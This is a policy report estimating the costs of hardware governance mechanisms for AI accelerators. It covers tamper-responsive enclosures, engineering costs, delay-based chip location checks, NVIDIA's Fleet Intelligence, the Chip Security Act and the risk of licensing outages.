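Designers cannot simply copy the enclosures of existing security hardware, mainly because of heat. A B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne, all of which must cross the enclosure's boundary.

If the boundary lies between the chip and its cooler, even a thin layer can trap too much heat:

temperature rise = power × thickness / (conductivity × area)

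An ordinary plastic film with a printed mesh would not work over the H100's 814 mm² die because it would trap too much heat. A layer 0.1 millimetres thick with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, typical of plastic film, would raise the chip's temperature by about 430°C at 700 watts. A special heat-conducting material at 5 watts per metre per degree would reduce the increase to 17°C, which might still force the owner to run the chip more slowly or cool it harder.

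The alternative is to enclose the cooler too. Air could flow through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, while a radio sensor checks that the foam is intact. In a liquid-cooled system, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. The coolant could also stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and release its heat through a heat exchanger at the boundary, but this would add parts and make the cooling less effective.

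### Why certified modules are a poor price guide

The closest commercial products are cryptographic coprocessors, which store keys and sign data inside a tamper-responsive casing. FIPS 140, a US government standard, rates their security from level 1 to 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. They found no public report of anyone breaking these devices, though they believe states could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

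The price of such a module would be a poor estimate of what an accelerator enclosure costs. It would overstate the cost of a mass-produced mesh and battery, because it also covers the module's own processor and software, as well as certification, whose cost the seller must recover from fewer customers than NVIDIA has. Because the module does not have to carry 900 gigabytes per second or remove hundreds of watts, its price would also understate the cost of cooling and fast connections. O'Gara and colleagues likewise note that much hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that adapting enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work.

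### A parts-cost estimate

The estimate below therefore adds up the cost of individual parts. Every component price is an assumption rather than a supplier's quote, and $30,000 is the working price for an H100 accelerator. The estimate excludes one-off engineering costs.

| Parts per accelerator | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor, memory and board | $25 | $250 | $600 |
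| Encryption and data-path hardware | $0 | $100 | $800 |
| Casing, mesh, seals and sensors | $15 | $200 | $600 |
| Battery and disabling circuit | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| Changes to cooling | $0 | $100 | $500 |
| Assembly and testing | $10 | $100 | $350 |
| Total | $50 | $800 | $3,000 |
| Share of a $30,000 accelerator | 0.2% | 2.7% | 10% |

The low case is a tamper-evident server whose eight accelerators share one $200 guarantee processor. It relies on existing cameras and the network cards' built-in encryption. The middle case puts a guarantee processor on each accelerator's network card and surrounds the whole server with a tamper-responsive enclosure, whose casing, mesh and sensors cost $1,600. In the high case, each accelerator has its own enclosure with a heat exchanger and an interlock fast enough for NVLink.

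The low, middle and high cases provide different levels of security, so their costs are not a range of estimates for the same protection. At the H100's listed price of $25,000 to $35,000, the middle case costs 2.3–3.2% of the chip's price and the high case 8.6–12%. Buyers would pay more if the manufacturer added its usual profit margin to the parts. The middle case exceeds the 1–2% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne suggest for typical scenarios, but their guideline is for the whole data centre, and accelerators are only part of that cost.

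Prototypes do not yet provide a better figure. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but do not report its cost or its effect on speed. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a research programme to build a mature prototype, but the programme would leave most work on energy costs, performance and maintenance to a later stage with industry.

Extra power use matters most where electricity is scarce. Rechecking results and encrypting NVLink traffic would take about 30 watts per accelerator on the earlier assumptions, or roughly $26 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But a data centre already using all its available power would have to run about 4% fewer accelerators. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the lost capacity would cost about $1,080 a year, averaged over all the accelerators it could have run without the extra load.

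### Repairs and false alarms

Accelerators fail often enough for repairs to matter. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 were unexpected, hardware caused about 363, or 15 a year for every 100 accelerators. Faults that need a repair inside the enclosure are probably much rarer, because some interruptions come from other equipment and others may end with a restart.

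Let f be the yearly chance that an accelerator needs a physical repair, w the share of those repairs that the enclosure makes impossible, and V the value of the accelerator:

expected loss per year = f × w × V

If f is 5%, w is one half and V is $30,000 (f and w are assumptions), the owner loses $750 a year per accelerator, nearly as much as the parts cost in the middle case. If f is 1%, the loss is $150 a year. Accelerators also lose value as they age. If V fell steadily to zero over five years, the total loss over that period with f at 5% would be about $1,900 instead of $3,750. An authorised workshop that could open and reseal enclosures would reduce the loss further, but the verifier would have to trust the workshop.

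Spare accelerators could keep a sealed system running, but they add to its cost. Suppose one in ten accelerators fails beyond repair during the system's life. An enclosure that needs eight working accelerators would require two spares, or 25% more accelerators, for a 93% chance of still having eight at the end. In a 72-accelerator rack, about 11 would have to be spares for the same confidence, or 18% more than the 61 it relies on. Owners could avoid some of this expense if their software tolerated missing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's NVL72, where central switches connect the GPUs, than in the grid that links Google's accelerators.

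False alarms do the most damage when the enclosure responds by destroying the chip. To keep the loss from destroyed chips below 1% of the purchase price over five years, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below 0.2% per accelerator per year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 200 accelerators a year, or about one every two days. The interruptions would matter less than the destroyed hardware because false alarms would add few of them. A cluster the size of Meta's would have 32 false alarms a year, compared with more than 3,000 interruptions at the Llama 3 rate.

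The 2024 memo includes a fail-safe that would make false alarms more likely. A powered circuit would keep the nanothermite from igniting, so a complete loss of power would set it off, and a flat battery could destroy a working accelerator. Wiping only the keys would be much cheaper, because an inspector could examine the device and issue new keys. But this might not stop an owner who had decided to break the rules openly.

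## One-off engineering cost and what it comes to per chip

Die area, parts and lost throughput add to the cost of every accelerator. Engineers also have to design the governance feature, test it and build its supporting systems before the first accelerator ships. Public proposals estimate the research stage at $10 million to $100 million, and a commercial version might bring the total to about $200 million. Spread over millions of accelerators, that is a few tens of dollars each. A vendor or state that made only 100,000 would pay $2,000 per accelerator.

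### What comes before the first sale

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding what the feature must do and which attacks it must resist. They then describe the circuit in code and verify it, using simulation and sometimes mathematical proof to look for cases where it behaves incorrectly. Verification is likely to cost more for a governance feature than for ordinary logic of the same size, because an owner who wants to escape a limit will search for obscure bugs that ordinary users rarely hit.

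Next, layout engineers place the circuit on the die, and the foundry makes the masks. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of them, and the calculations below assume $20 million for a full set.

The feature also needs firmware and, for a licensing scheme, a key-management system. According to O'Gara and colleagues, each chip would need a permanent identity number. The licence provider must protect its private key and issue licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of that system has to exist before the provider can issue the first licence. Some companies would have a head start, such as Intel, which already sells licences that unlock features on its chips under the name Intel On Demand.

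The remaining costs are for outside checks. Security reviewers attack the design to find flaws, and a certifier tests it against a standard. Petrie and Aarne suggest a process like FIPS 140 certification for the guarantee processor. O'Gara and colleagues want similar standards tailored to AI hardware, but someone would first have to pay for those standards to be written.

An independent audit is for people who do not trust the chip's maker or the maker's government. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, cites one reason for some suspicion (CNAS, 2024): the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, a supposed security device, had a back door for government officials. Auditors of a governance feature would have to examine both the design and a random sample of finished chips, because a manufacturer could add a back door after the design was complete.

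### Why a late addition costs more

If a governance feature is included from the start of a chip project, engineers can reserve space for it. The maker pays only for the extra effort, because the feature shares the layout work, test runs and masks that the chip needs anyway.

Adding the same feature after the design is finished means redoing some of the work the maker has already paid for. New logic moves the circuits and wires around it, so engineers have to check the timing again and repeat many of the tests. If the foundry has already made the masks, it must replace some or all of them. A small fix may need new masks only for the wiring layers, provided the designers left spare gates on the die. Adding thousands of security blocks would require new transistors, and so probably a full set of new masks.

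This example uses assumed figures. The feature costs $15 million to design and verify. Adding it late might also require $20 million for masks and $25 million to redo the layout and retest the whole chip.

| | Total cost | Per chip, 5 million chips | Per chip, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added at the start | $15 million | $3 | $150 |
| Added after the masks exist | $60 million | $12 | $600 |

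Petrie avoids the late penalty by proposing security blocks for upcoming generations of chips. He regards adding them as standard procedure, because chips already contain many design blocks from outside suppliers. That comparison is fair for one self-contained block but weaker for 10,000 blocks scattered through the chip's critical logic, where each placement can affect timing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that on-chip verification uses the same chip to run a workload and to check it, so improving the security features after launch may mean replacing the whole AI chip. It suggests using separate verification hardware instead. A separate guarantee processor would need its own masks, but it could use an older and cheaper manufacturing process, and its designers could revise it without redesigning the accelerator.

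Firmware needs no masks. A maker can also send it to chips already in use, which spreads the cost over those chips as well as future ones.

### The public figures

The best-known policy reports mostly describe the engineering effort without estimating its cost in dollars. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips. Current chips already have some of the parts, and CNAS thinks "moderate development effort" could probably supply the rest. It considers protection against physical tampering the main technical challenge, and estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of involved technical work.

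Turning that estimate into a budget requires an assumption about staff. If 100 engineers did the work at $400,000 each per year, including tools and overheads, the labour would cost $60 million to $160 million. Adding $20 million for masks and $20 million for key management, certification and audit would bring the total to between $100 million and $200 million. The team size is a guess, and doubling it would raise the upper total to $360 million.

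In the same month, RAND, a US research organisation, published a report by Kulp and colleagues on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers policy objectives, threats, attacks and protective measures, but not cost. The report has still influenced the discussion of cost, because Ansari bases his case for reusing the H100's counters on it.

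Kulp later co-wrote the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, which attributes the added cost to research, testing and any extra components. The report considers a small percentage increase plausible because leading AI chips are already expensive, but it gives no figures. This argument works for a chip that sells in large numbers but is much less reliable for a small production run.

Petrie and Aarne outline a third-party programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working flexHEG system compatible with leading accelerators. They divide it into four projects and estimate the labour for each. The last column below converts those estimates to dollars at the same assumed $400,000 per person-year.

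| Work | Person-years | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | $0.8–4 million |
| Guarantee processor: study of existing network cards | 2–4 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Guarantee processor: new open design | 10–40 | $4–16 million |
| Recording and checking an accelerator's computations | about 24 | $9.6 million |
| Automated checks of compliance with rules | 14 or more | $5.6 million or more |
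| Total | 52–92 or more | $21–37 million or more |

On these numbers, $10 million would pay for the whole programme only if a person-year cost less than about $190,000. The upper end of $100 million looks more realistic, since it leaves about $60 million for making test chips, hiring attackers to probe them and combining the four projects. Petrie and Aarne advise starting each project small and expanding the ones that need it, so they may not intend the lower figure to cover everything.

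IFP proposes a three-year programme costing around $30 million. It could consist of either competing teams under a government agency such as DARPA, the US defence research agency, or a single non-profit built for the task. The proposal's author also co-wrote the flexHEG reports, so the $30 million does not independently confirm Petrie and Aarne's range.

Neither budget covers a commercial accelerator. IFP's programme would stop at level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, with a prototype working in a relevant environment. Ansari reserves levels 7 to 9 for mechanisms deployable now. Industry would have to finance the steps between the prototype and a deployable mechanism, including the expensive work of fitting the feature into a particular chip.

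For scale, International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has estimated that designing a complete 5-nanometre chip costs about $540 million. The H100 uses a process of that class. The estimate is modelled, and consultancies' totals depend on how much software and reused design they count. NVIDIA's reported research and development spending is a firmer figure, about $12.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but it covers everything the company develops.

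| Figure | Source | What it covers | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10–100 million | Petrie and Aarne | Third-party flexHEG development | Proposers' rough range |
| About $30 million | IFP | Three-year prototype programme | Proposed budget |
| About $540 million | International Business Strategies | Complete 5-nanometre chip design | Consultancy estimate |
| $12.9 billion | NVIDIA | One year of company-wide research | Published accounts |

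$200 million would be 37% of the consultancy's estimate for developing a whole chip. That seems high for one feature, even allowing for the licence servers and outside audits that an ordinary chip doesn't need. The same sum would be 1.6% of NVIDIA's research spending for one year.

### The same bill at different volumes

The table spreads IFP's $30 million and the illustrative $200 million over different numbers of chips, using the $30,000 working price of an H100.

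| Chips sharing the cost | $30 million | $200 million | $200 million as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | $300 | $2,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 million | $30 | $200 | 0.7% |
| 5 million | $6 | $40 | 0.1% |

For a large vendor, uncertainty about the total hardly matters. Even three times the estimated cost would add only $120 to each of 5 million accelerators, less than an owner would lose in a year from a 1% drop in throughput. At 250,000 chips, the $200 million comes to $800 each, which equals the estimated parts cost of the middle enclosure design, and at lower volumes engineering costs more per chip than those parts.

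The number of chips that share the one-off cost depends on the rule as well as the market. Suppose a government required the feature only on exports, and exports were a tenth of a vendor's 5 million chips. If the vendor made a separate version for export, the cost would be $400 per exported chip. The vendor would do better to build the feature into every chip and switch it on only where the rule applied, since all the chips could then use the same masks.

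Part of the engineering cost recurs with each chip generation. A vendor can reuse its licence servers and much of its verified code, but each new accelerator needs a fresh layout and more testing. If $80 million of the $200 million recurred each time, a vendor selling 100,000 chips per generation would still pay $800 per chip for the second generation.

Small vendors may also have more to build. CNAS names AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA as firms whose chips already have many of the necessary features. A newcomer without secure start-up or attestation would have to build those too, and then spread a larger total cost over fewer chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have begun designing chips. These companies can afford the engineering, but each separate design adds integration work for the industry as a whole.

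A state that makes its own accelerators in small numbers also has to spread the one-off cost over few chips, and those chips often sell for less. If it made 100,000 chips that sold for $10,000 each, a one-off cost of $200 million would add $2,000, or 20%, to the price of each. The state might also refuse to use a foreign company's closed security module, which would rule out the easiest way to save money.

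### Sharing an open design

An open design spreads part of the cost over several manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design published so that anyone can audit it and any manufacturer can build it into other hardware. The design could start from existing open projects such as OpenTitan. CNAS recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, create reference implementations for wide industry use. It also suggests that academic or commercial laboratories outside the chip companies might develop tamper-proof enclosures.

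For the calculation, let S be the cost of work that vendors can share, I the cost of fitting the result into one vendor's chip, and N that vendor's volume:

cost per chip = S / (chips from all vendors) + I / N

Suppose two vendors can share $120 million of the $200 million cost, but not the remaining $80 million. One vendor makes 5 million chips and the other makes 100,000, and they divide the shared cost by volume.

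| Vendor | Working alone | Sharing a design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million chips | $40 | $39.50 |
| 100,000 chips | $2,000 | $824 |

The small vendor saves 59%. The large vendor saves about 50 cents per chip and may lose more than that in meetings and compromises, so it has almost no financial reason to take part. Public money could pay for the shared work instead. Alternatively, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states in a chip-supply agreement convene experts to improve the security features together.

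Sharing works best for a self-contained processor. Its code can move from one chip to another, although engineers still have to lay out the processor again for each manufacturing process. Random number generators and tamper sensors depend on physical properties of the chip, so they need more adaptation. Security logic spread through an accelerator's arithmetic units is even harder to reuse. Petrie and Aarne accept that this integration makes the system less portable, and O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's dominant chips.

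A single flaw in a shared design could also expose every vendor's chips. States that wanted three manufacturers to make the guarantee processor, to guard against hidden back doors, could use the same code for all three but would probably pay for three sets of masks.

Vendors could save more by buying the same finished part. If one manufacturer put the guarantee processor on a network card that suited several accelerators, its customers would share the cost of masks and certification as well as design, and much of the $80 million in separate integration work might be unnecessary. Accelerator makers and data-centre operators would still have to cooperate, since a network card affects performance and has to work with the rest of their equipment.

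## What deployed location checks show about cost

A location check avoids most of the engineering cost of a new on-chip feature, because recent accelerators already contain the signing key it needs. It also puts almost no load on the chip. The main expenses are servers, software, staff and dealing with unclear readings, and public estimates range from under $1 million over several years to $12.5 million a year. NVIDIA already gives customers a monitoring tool that can report which country their GPUs are in. A licence that must be renewed periodically needs similar equipment, but an outage at the licensing authority could leave accelerators idle and cost their owners millions of dollars a day.

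### How delay limits distance

Delay-based location checking works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number from a known location and times the signed reply. Each check uses a new number, so the chip's owner cannot prepare a reply in advance.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 kilometres of distance.

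Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. The signed reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, so the chip is within 800 kilometres of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds over fibre, and 13 even at the full speed of light, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China.

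The true distance is probably much shorter than 800 kilometres, because the 8 milliseconds include signing, detours and queues in network equipment, which can only add to the delay. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far. If congestion raised the delay to 25 milliseconds, the limit would grow to 2,500 kilometres and no longer exclude Hainan, even though the chip had not moved. The landmark would have to repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

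The verifier could subtract the time the chip normally takes to sign, but each millisecond subtracted in error shrinks the limit on the chip's distance by 100 kilometres. A smuggler who found a faster way to sign could exploit that. The check can also be no stronger than the chip's protection of its key, because a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a copy at the approved site.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, calls delay-based checks the most promising approach. They are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that GPS signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls.

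The load on the chip is tiny. If signing took 50 milliseconds (an assumed figure) and the landmark sent a challenge every hour, the chip would spend 1.2 seconds a day on replies. If all other work stopped during that time, throughput would fall by 0.0014%, which for an H100 would mean losing about 37 cents of rental income a year. The actual loss should be smaller, since the chip's security module can sign while the rest of the chip keeps working.

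### Servers, staff and disputed readings

IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer applies that figure only to the firmware update, and reports a second IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. Those servers alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so the two estimates cannot both be the full cost of the same scheme.

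Renting ordinary cloud servers might close most of the gap. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud for its landmarks. At an assumed $50 a month each, 500 small cloud servers would cost $300,000 a year, or $900,000 over three years, which is within IAPS's $1 million. But the verifier would have to trust the cloud company about where each server was, and the company might not have a site close enough to every data centre.

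The landmarks would cost between 30 cents and $12.50 per chip each year if a million exported chips shared the expense, or between $3 and $125 if 100,000 did. Even $125 is less than half the $263 that an H100 owner would lose each year from a 1% drop in throughput.

Investigating unclear readings could cost as much as the servers. A chip may fail to reply because it is switched off, awaiting repair, behind a firewall or in a smuggler's warehouse, and someone has to find out which. If 1% of a million chips each needed four hours of investigation a year, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 full-time employees. At $240,000 each, the average the Congressional Budget Office uses for US export-control staff, they would cost $4.8 million a year. If only 0.1% needed investigation, two employees would be enough.

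There might be far fewer separate cases than chips, because one network fault can stop every chip in a data centre from responding. Some correct readings would need investigation too. An article in Tech Policy Press that opposes chip tracking gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running regional services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, so an enforcement agency would still need customer records.

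### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The largest deployment so far is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA introduced in December 2025. NVIDIA described it as an optional service that customers install themselves, which can read data from a GPU but not change its settings. It also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. Converge Digest (2026) dated the general release to May 2026.

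The product page describes a maintenance tool more than a tracking device. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each server collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, link health and errors, then sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The service also runs an attestation check on the GPU's firmware and configuration once a day or on demand.

Customers pay nothing for the service. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A rule that relied on the tool's attestation would leave out many accelerators already in use, including H100s, unless NVIDIA extended attestation to Hopper.

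That page lets customers view GPUs in groups that they have enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. This records where the customer placed the GPUs, and the page does not describe any measurement of distance. The evidence for a delay-based check comes from news reports. An NVIDIA official quoted by TRT World before the launch said the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese article that draws on The Register, reports that the signed data includes network delay. NVIDIA and US export officials can then compare the result with the data centre named on the export licence.

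On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some cloud providers outside the US that specialise in AI computing will have to use it, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CafeF says the rule covers all such providers. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company has not said how it will enforce the rule or penalise customers who ignore it.

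NVIDIA says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one leading developer's cluster. That figure includes GPUs whether or not they have passed a distance test, and it dates from a period when use was voluntary, so smugglers had no reason to use the tool. The deployment is good evidence that the software can run on a large scale at little cost to honest customers, but much weaker evidence about the cost of handling customers who resist.

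NVIDIA charges nothing for the service, but it still pays for servers and support. In return, it collects anonymous fault data that it plans to use to predict failures, and customers get early warnings of broken hardware. A government scheme that only checked location would not have these benefits to offset its cost. NVIDIA's page does not give the two figures a regulator would most need, the company's running costs and the share of GPUs that produce unexplained readings.

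### What the Chip Security Act would cost

The Chip Security Act is a US bill intended to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025 (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025), and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

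That mechanism need not be on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to decide which to require. Transformer gave the deadline in the original bill as 180 days. The longer period suits a firmware update, which IAPS thinks could take as little as six months, but not a major change to chip architecture, which typically takes two to three years.

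The bill was not yet law on 18 November 2026. Rehman wrote that day that Congress was negotiating its inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and that the final text was due in December. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises this route because it limits debate on the proposal.

The only official cost estimate, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), covers a small part of the expense. It puts government spending at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which would pay for the equivalent of ten more employees to write the rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

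That $12 million excludes what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms. Under US budget law, the office estimates the cost of new mandates on private companies. But exporters of advanced chips already need a licence that the government can refuse, so the office does not count extra licence conditions, including security mechanisms, as mandates. It counted only a duty on companies without licences to supply information on request, and it expects that duty to cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. The threshold is a reporting limit, not an estimate of the bill's cost.

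Some lawmakers wanted better cost figures before choosing a mechanism. An amendment dated 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would order an assessment that includes potential costs and recommends a feasible and cost-effective set of mechanisms.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposes the bill. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), chief executive John Neuffer called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and described such features as complex and costly.

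NVIDIA is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled that its representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the remark from his interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

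Both positions could be partly right. The association represents many companies, and some may sell chips without the keys and attestation that NVIDIA already has. It also objects specifically to on-chip mechanisms, while the committee's bill would allow inspections instead. But "untested" is hard to defend for NVIDIA's chips now that the company requires some customers to use its own tool. Foster's account also has limits, because he supports the bill, the remark is secondhand, and a company's ability to build a feature doesn't show that the feature would be cheap to operate.

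### Inspections and sworn declarations

Companies could comply by using signals from the chip, letting inspectors visit, or declaring under oath where their chips are. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals from the chip were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site.

CSET's own account supports a narrower claim. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them.

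This compares the cost-effectiveness of two methods. CSET reviewed five categories (physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation), but not sworn declarations. It found that only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory tools fell short on security, which matters for Fleet Intelligence because much of what NVIDIA's page describes is inventory management.

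A rough calculation shows how a method can be more cost-effective without being the cheapest. For the table, suppose one million exported chips are spread over 500 sites, each inspection costs $20,000, and each declaration takes ten hours of staff time at $120 an hour.

| Method | Cost per year | Cost per chip | How often it checks a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn declaration | $0.6 million | $0.60 | Once a year, on the company's word |
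| Physical inspection | $10 million | $10 | Once a year |
| Delay-based check, rented landmarks | $0.3 million | $0.30 | Every hour |
| Delay-based check, dedicated landmarks | $2.5–12.5 million | $2.50–12.50 | Every hour |

The delay-based figures exclude investigations, which could add several million dollars, but the method would still check each chip thousands of times for about the price of one visit. Monthly inspections would cost $120 million and still give a smuggler weeks between visits to move the chips. Rehman adds that a site could hide evidence before a predictable inspection.

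Sworn declarations cost little because they involve no verification. They might deter an established company with assets to lose. But Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that smugglers usually buy through shell companies or distributors in a third country, relabel the chips and ship them on. The shell companies then disappear, so there would be nobody to punish for a false declaration.

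Feldgoise acknowledges that delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious readings. Under the table's assumptions, 50 follow-up visits a year would cost $1 million, so combining the two methods could cost much less than inspecting every site.

### The running cost of licences

A location check can reveal that someone has moved a chip but cannot stop the chip from working. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page advocating for the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify their operating licences before connecting.

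Issuing the licences would be cheap. Even if each chip had 1,000 security blocks, each needing a new licence every day, a million chips would require only about 11,600 signatures a second, which a few specialised signing machines could supply. Staff would cost more, because the service would have to run day and night, protect its signing key and resolve mistaken refusals. Thirty employees at the Budget Office's average of $240,000 would cost $7.2 million a year, or $7.20 per chip for a million chips and $72 per chip for 100,000.

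The larger risk is an outage. If a licensing service fails for long enough, licences expire and the chips stop. At $3 per accelerator-hour, leaving 100,000 accelerators idle costs $7.2 million a day. The chips keep working when a landmark fails, although the verifier misses some readings.

The loss depends on how long licences last and how early chips renew them. Let T be the length of a licence, g the time left when a chip normally renews it, and d the length of the outage. If expiry times are evenly spread and d is longer than g but no longer than T:

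average idle time per chip = (d − g)² / (2 × (T − g))

If d is shorter than g, no chip stops. The formula applies to chips that work independently, as many do when they serve models to users. But in a large training run, losing one chip can halt all the others. With 100,000 chips on 30-day licences, one licence expires every 26 seconds on average, so an outage would stop the run almost at once unless spares could take over.

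| Licence rule | Loss from a one-day outage, independent chips | Loss from a one-day outage, one training run |
|---|---|---|
| One-day licence, renewed at expiry | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |
| 30-day licence, renewed at expiry | $120,000 | $7.2 million |
| 30-day licence, renewed a week early | $0 | $0 |

These figures are for 100,000 H100s and leave out any loss of unsaved training progress. If all the chips in the run had 30-day licences with the same expiry time, a one-day outage would stop them only if it covered the renewal, so the average loss would fall to $120,000.

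Early renewal protects owners better, but not against a long outage. If the service failed for ten days, a training run with a week of licence time in reserve would still stop for three days, at a cost of $21.6 million. Relying on a single service would also let an attacker damage many AI companies at once by targeting it. Two independent licensing centres would reduce that risk, but they would require a second staff and a second copy of the signing key, which would also need protection.

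Longer licences also weaken enforcement. If the authority refused to renew a smuggled chip's licence, the chip could keep running until its current licence expired, which might take 30 days. A one-day licence would stop it much sooner, but would let honest owners keep working through a failure for less than a day. A limit based on computation rather than time would involve the same trade-off, because the unused allowance that keeps an honest owner working through an outage would also keep a smuggler's chip running.

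## Who would pay, and how much cost is acceptable

When a licensing service fails, the accelerator's owner loses income even though someone else caused the failure. A chipmaker pays for an added part but may pass the cost on by raising prices, and a cloud operator may then raise its rents. A company as profitable as NVIDIA could afford most of the parts. Slowdowns usually cost more than added parts, and AI developers and their customers would bear most of that cost. They might still accept a large cost if their rivals faced the same one.

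### From the first payer to the last

| Cost | First payer | Likely final payer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, silicon and parts | Chipmaker | Chip buyers if the maker can raise prices, otherwise its shareholders |
| Lost throughput | Whoever runs work on the accelerator | Users of AI services if all providers slow down, otherwise the slower provider |
| Repairs and false alarms | Accelerator's owner, or the chipmaker under warranty | Mostly companies that rent accelerators |
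| Landmarks, inspectors and licence staff | State, or a chipmaker running the service | Taxpayers, or chip buyers through fees |
| Licensing outage | Accelerator's owner | The same owner, unless a contract or law makes the service liable |

Who first bears the cost of a slowdown depends on the contract. A developer who rents an accelerator for $3 an hour bears it at once, because the rent stays the same while the chip does less work. A company that sells a model's answers by the token has fewer tokens to sell, so it loses income until it can raise its prices, which is easier if its competitors have slowed down too.

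NVIDIA would share the loss under some of its newer contracts. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company guarantees some cloud operators a minimum income and takes a share of their rental revenue above that level. If a governance feature made accelerators less valuable to rent, NVIDIA would earn less from its share and might have to pay out on more guarantees.

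### How much NVIDIA could pass on

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%. After research, sales and administration costs, its operating income was $77.5 billion. At that rate, about six hours of operating income would cover the illustrative $200 million cost of engineering a governance feature.

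These are company-wide averages, but they give a rough idea of how much added cost NVIDIA could absorb on each sale. If NVIDIA earned the average margin on a $30,000 accelerator, it would keep about $22,400. Paying for the $800 of parts in the middle enclosure design would lower the margin from 74.8% to 72.1%, and the $3,000 design would lower it to 64.8%.

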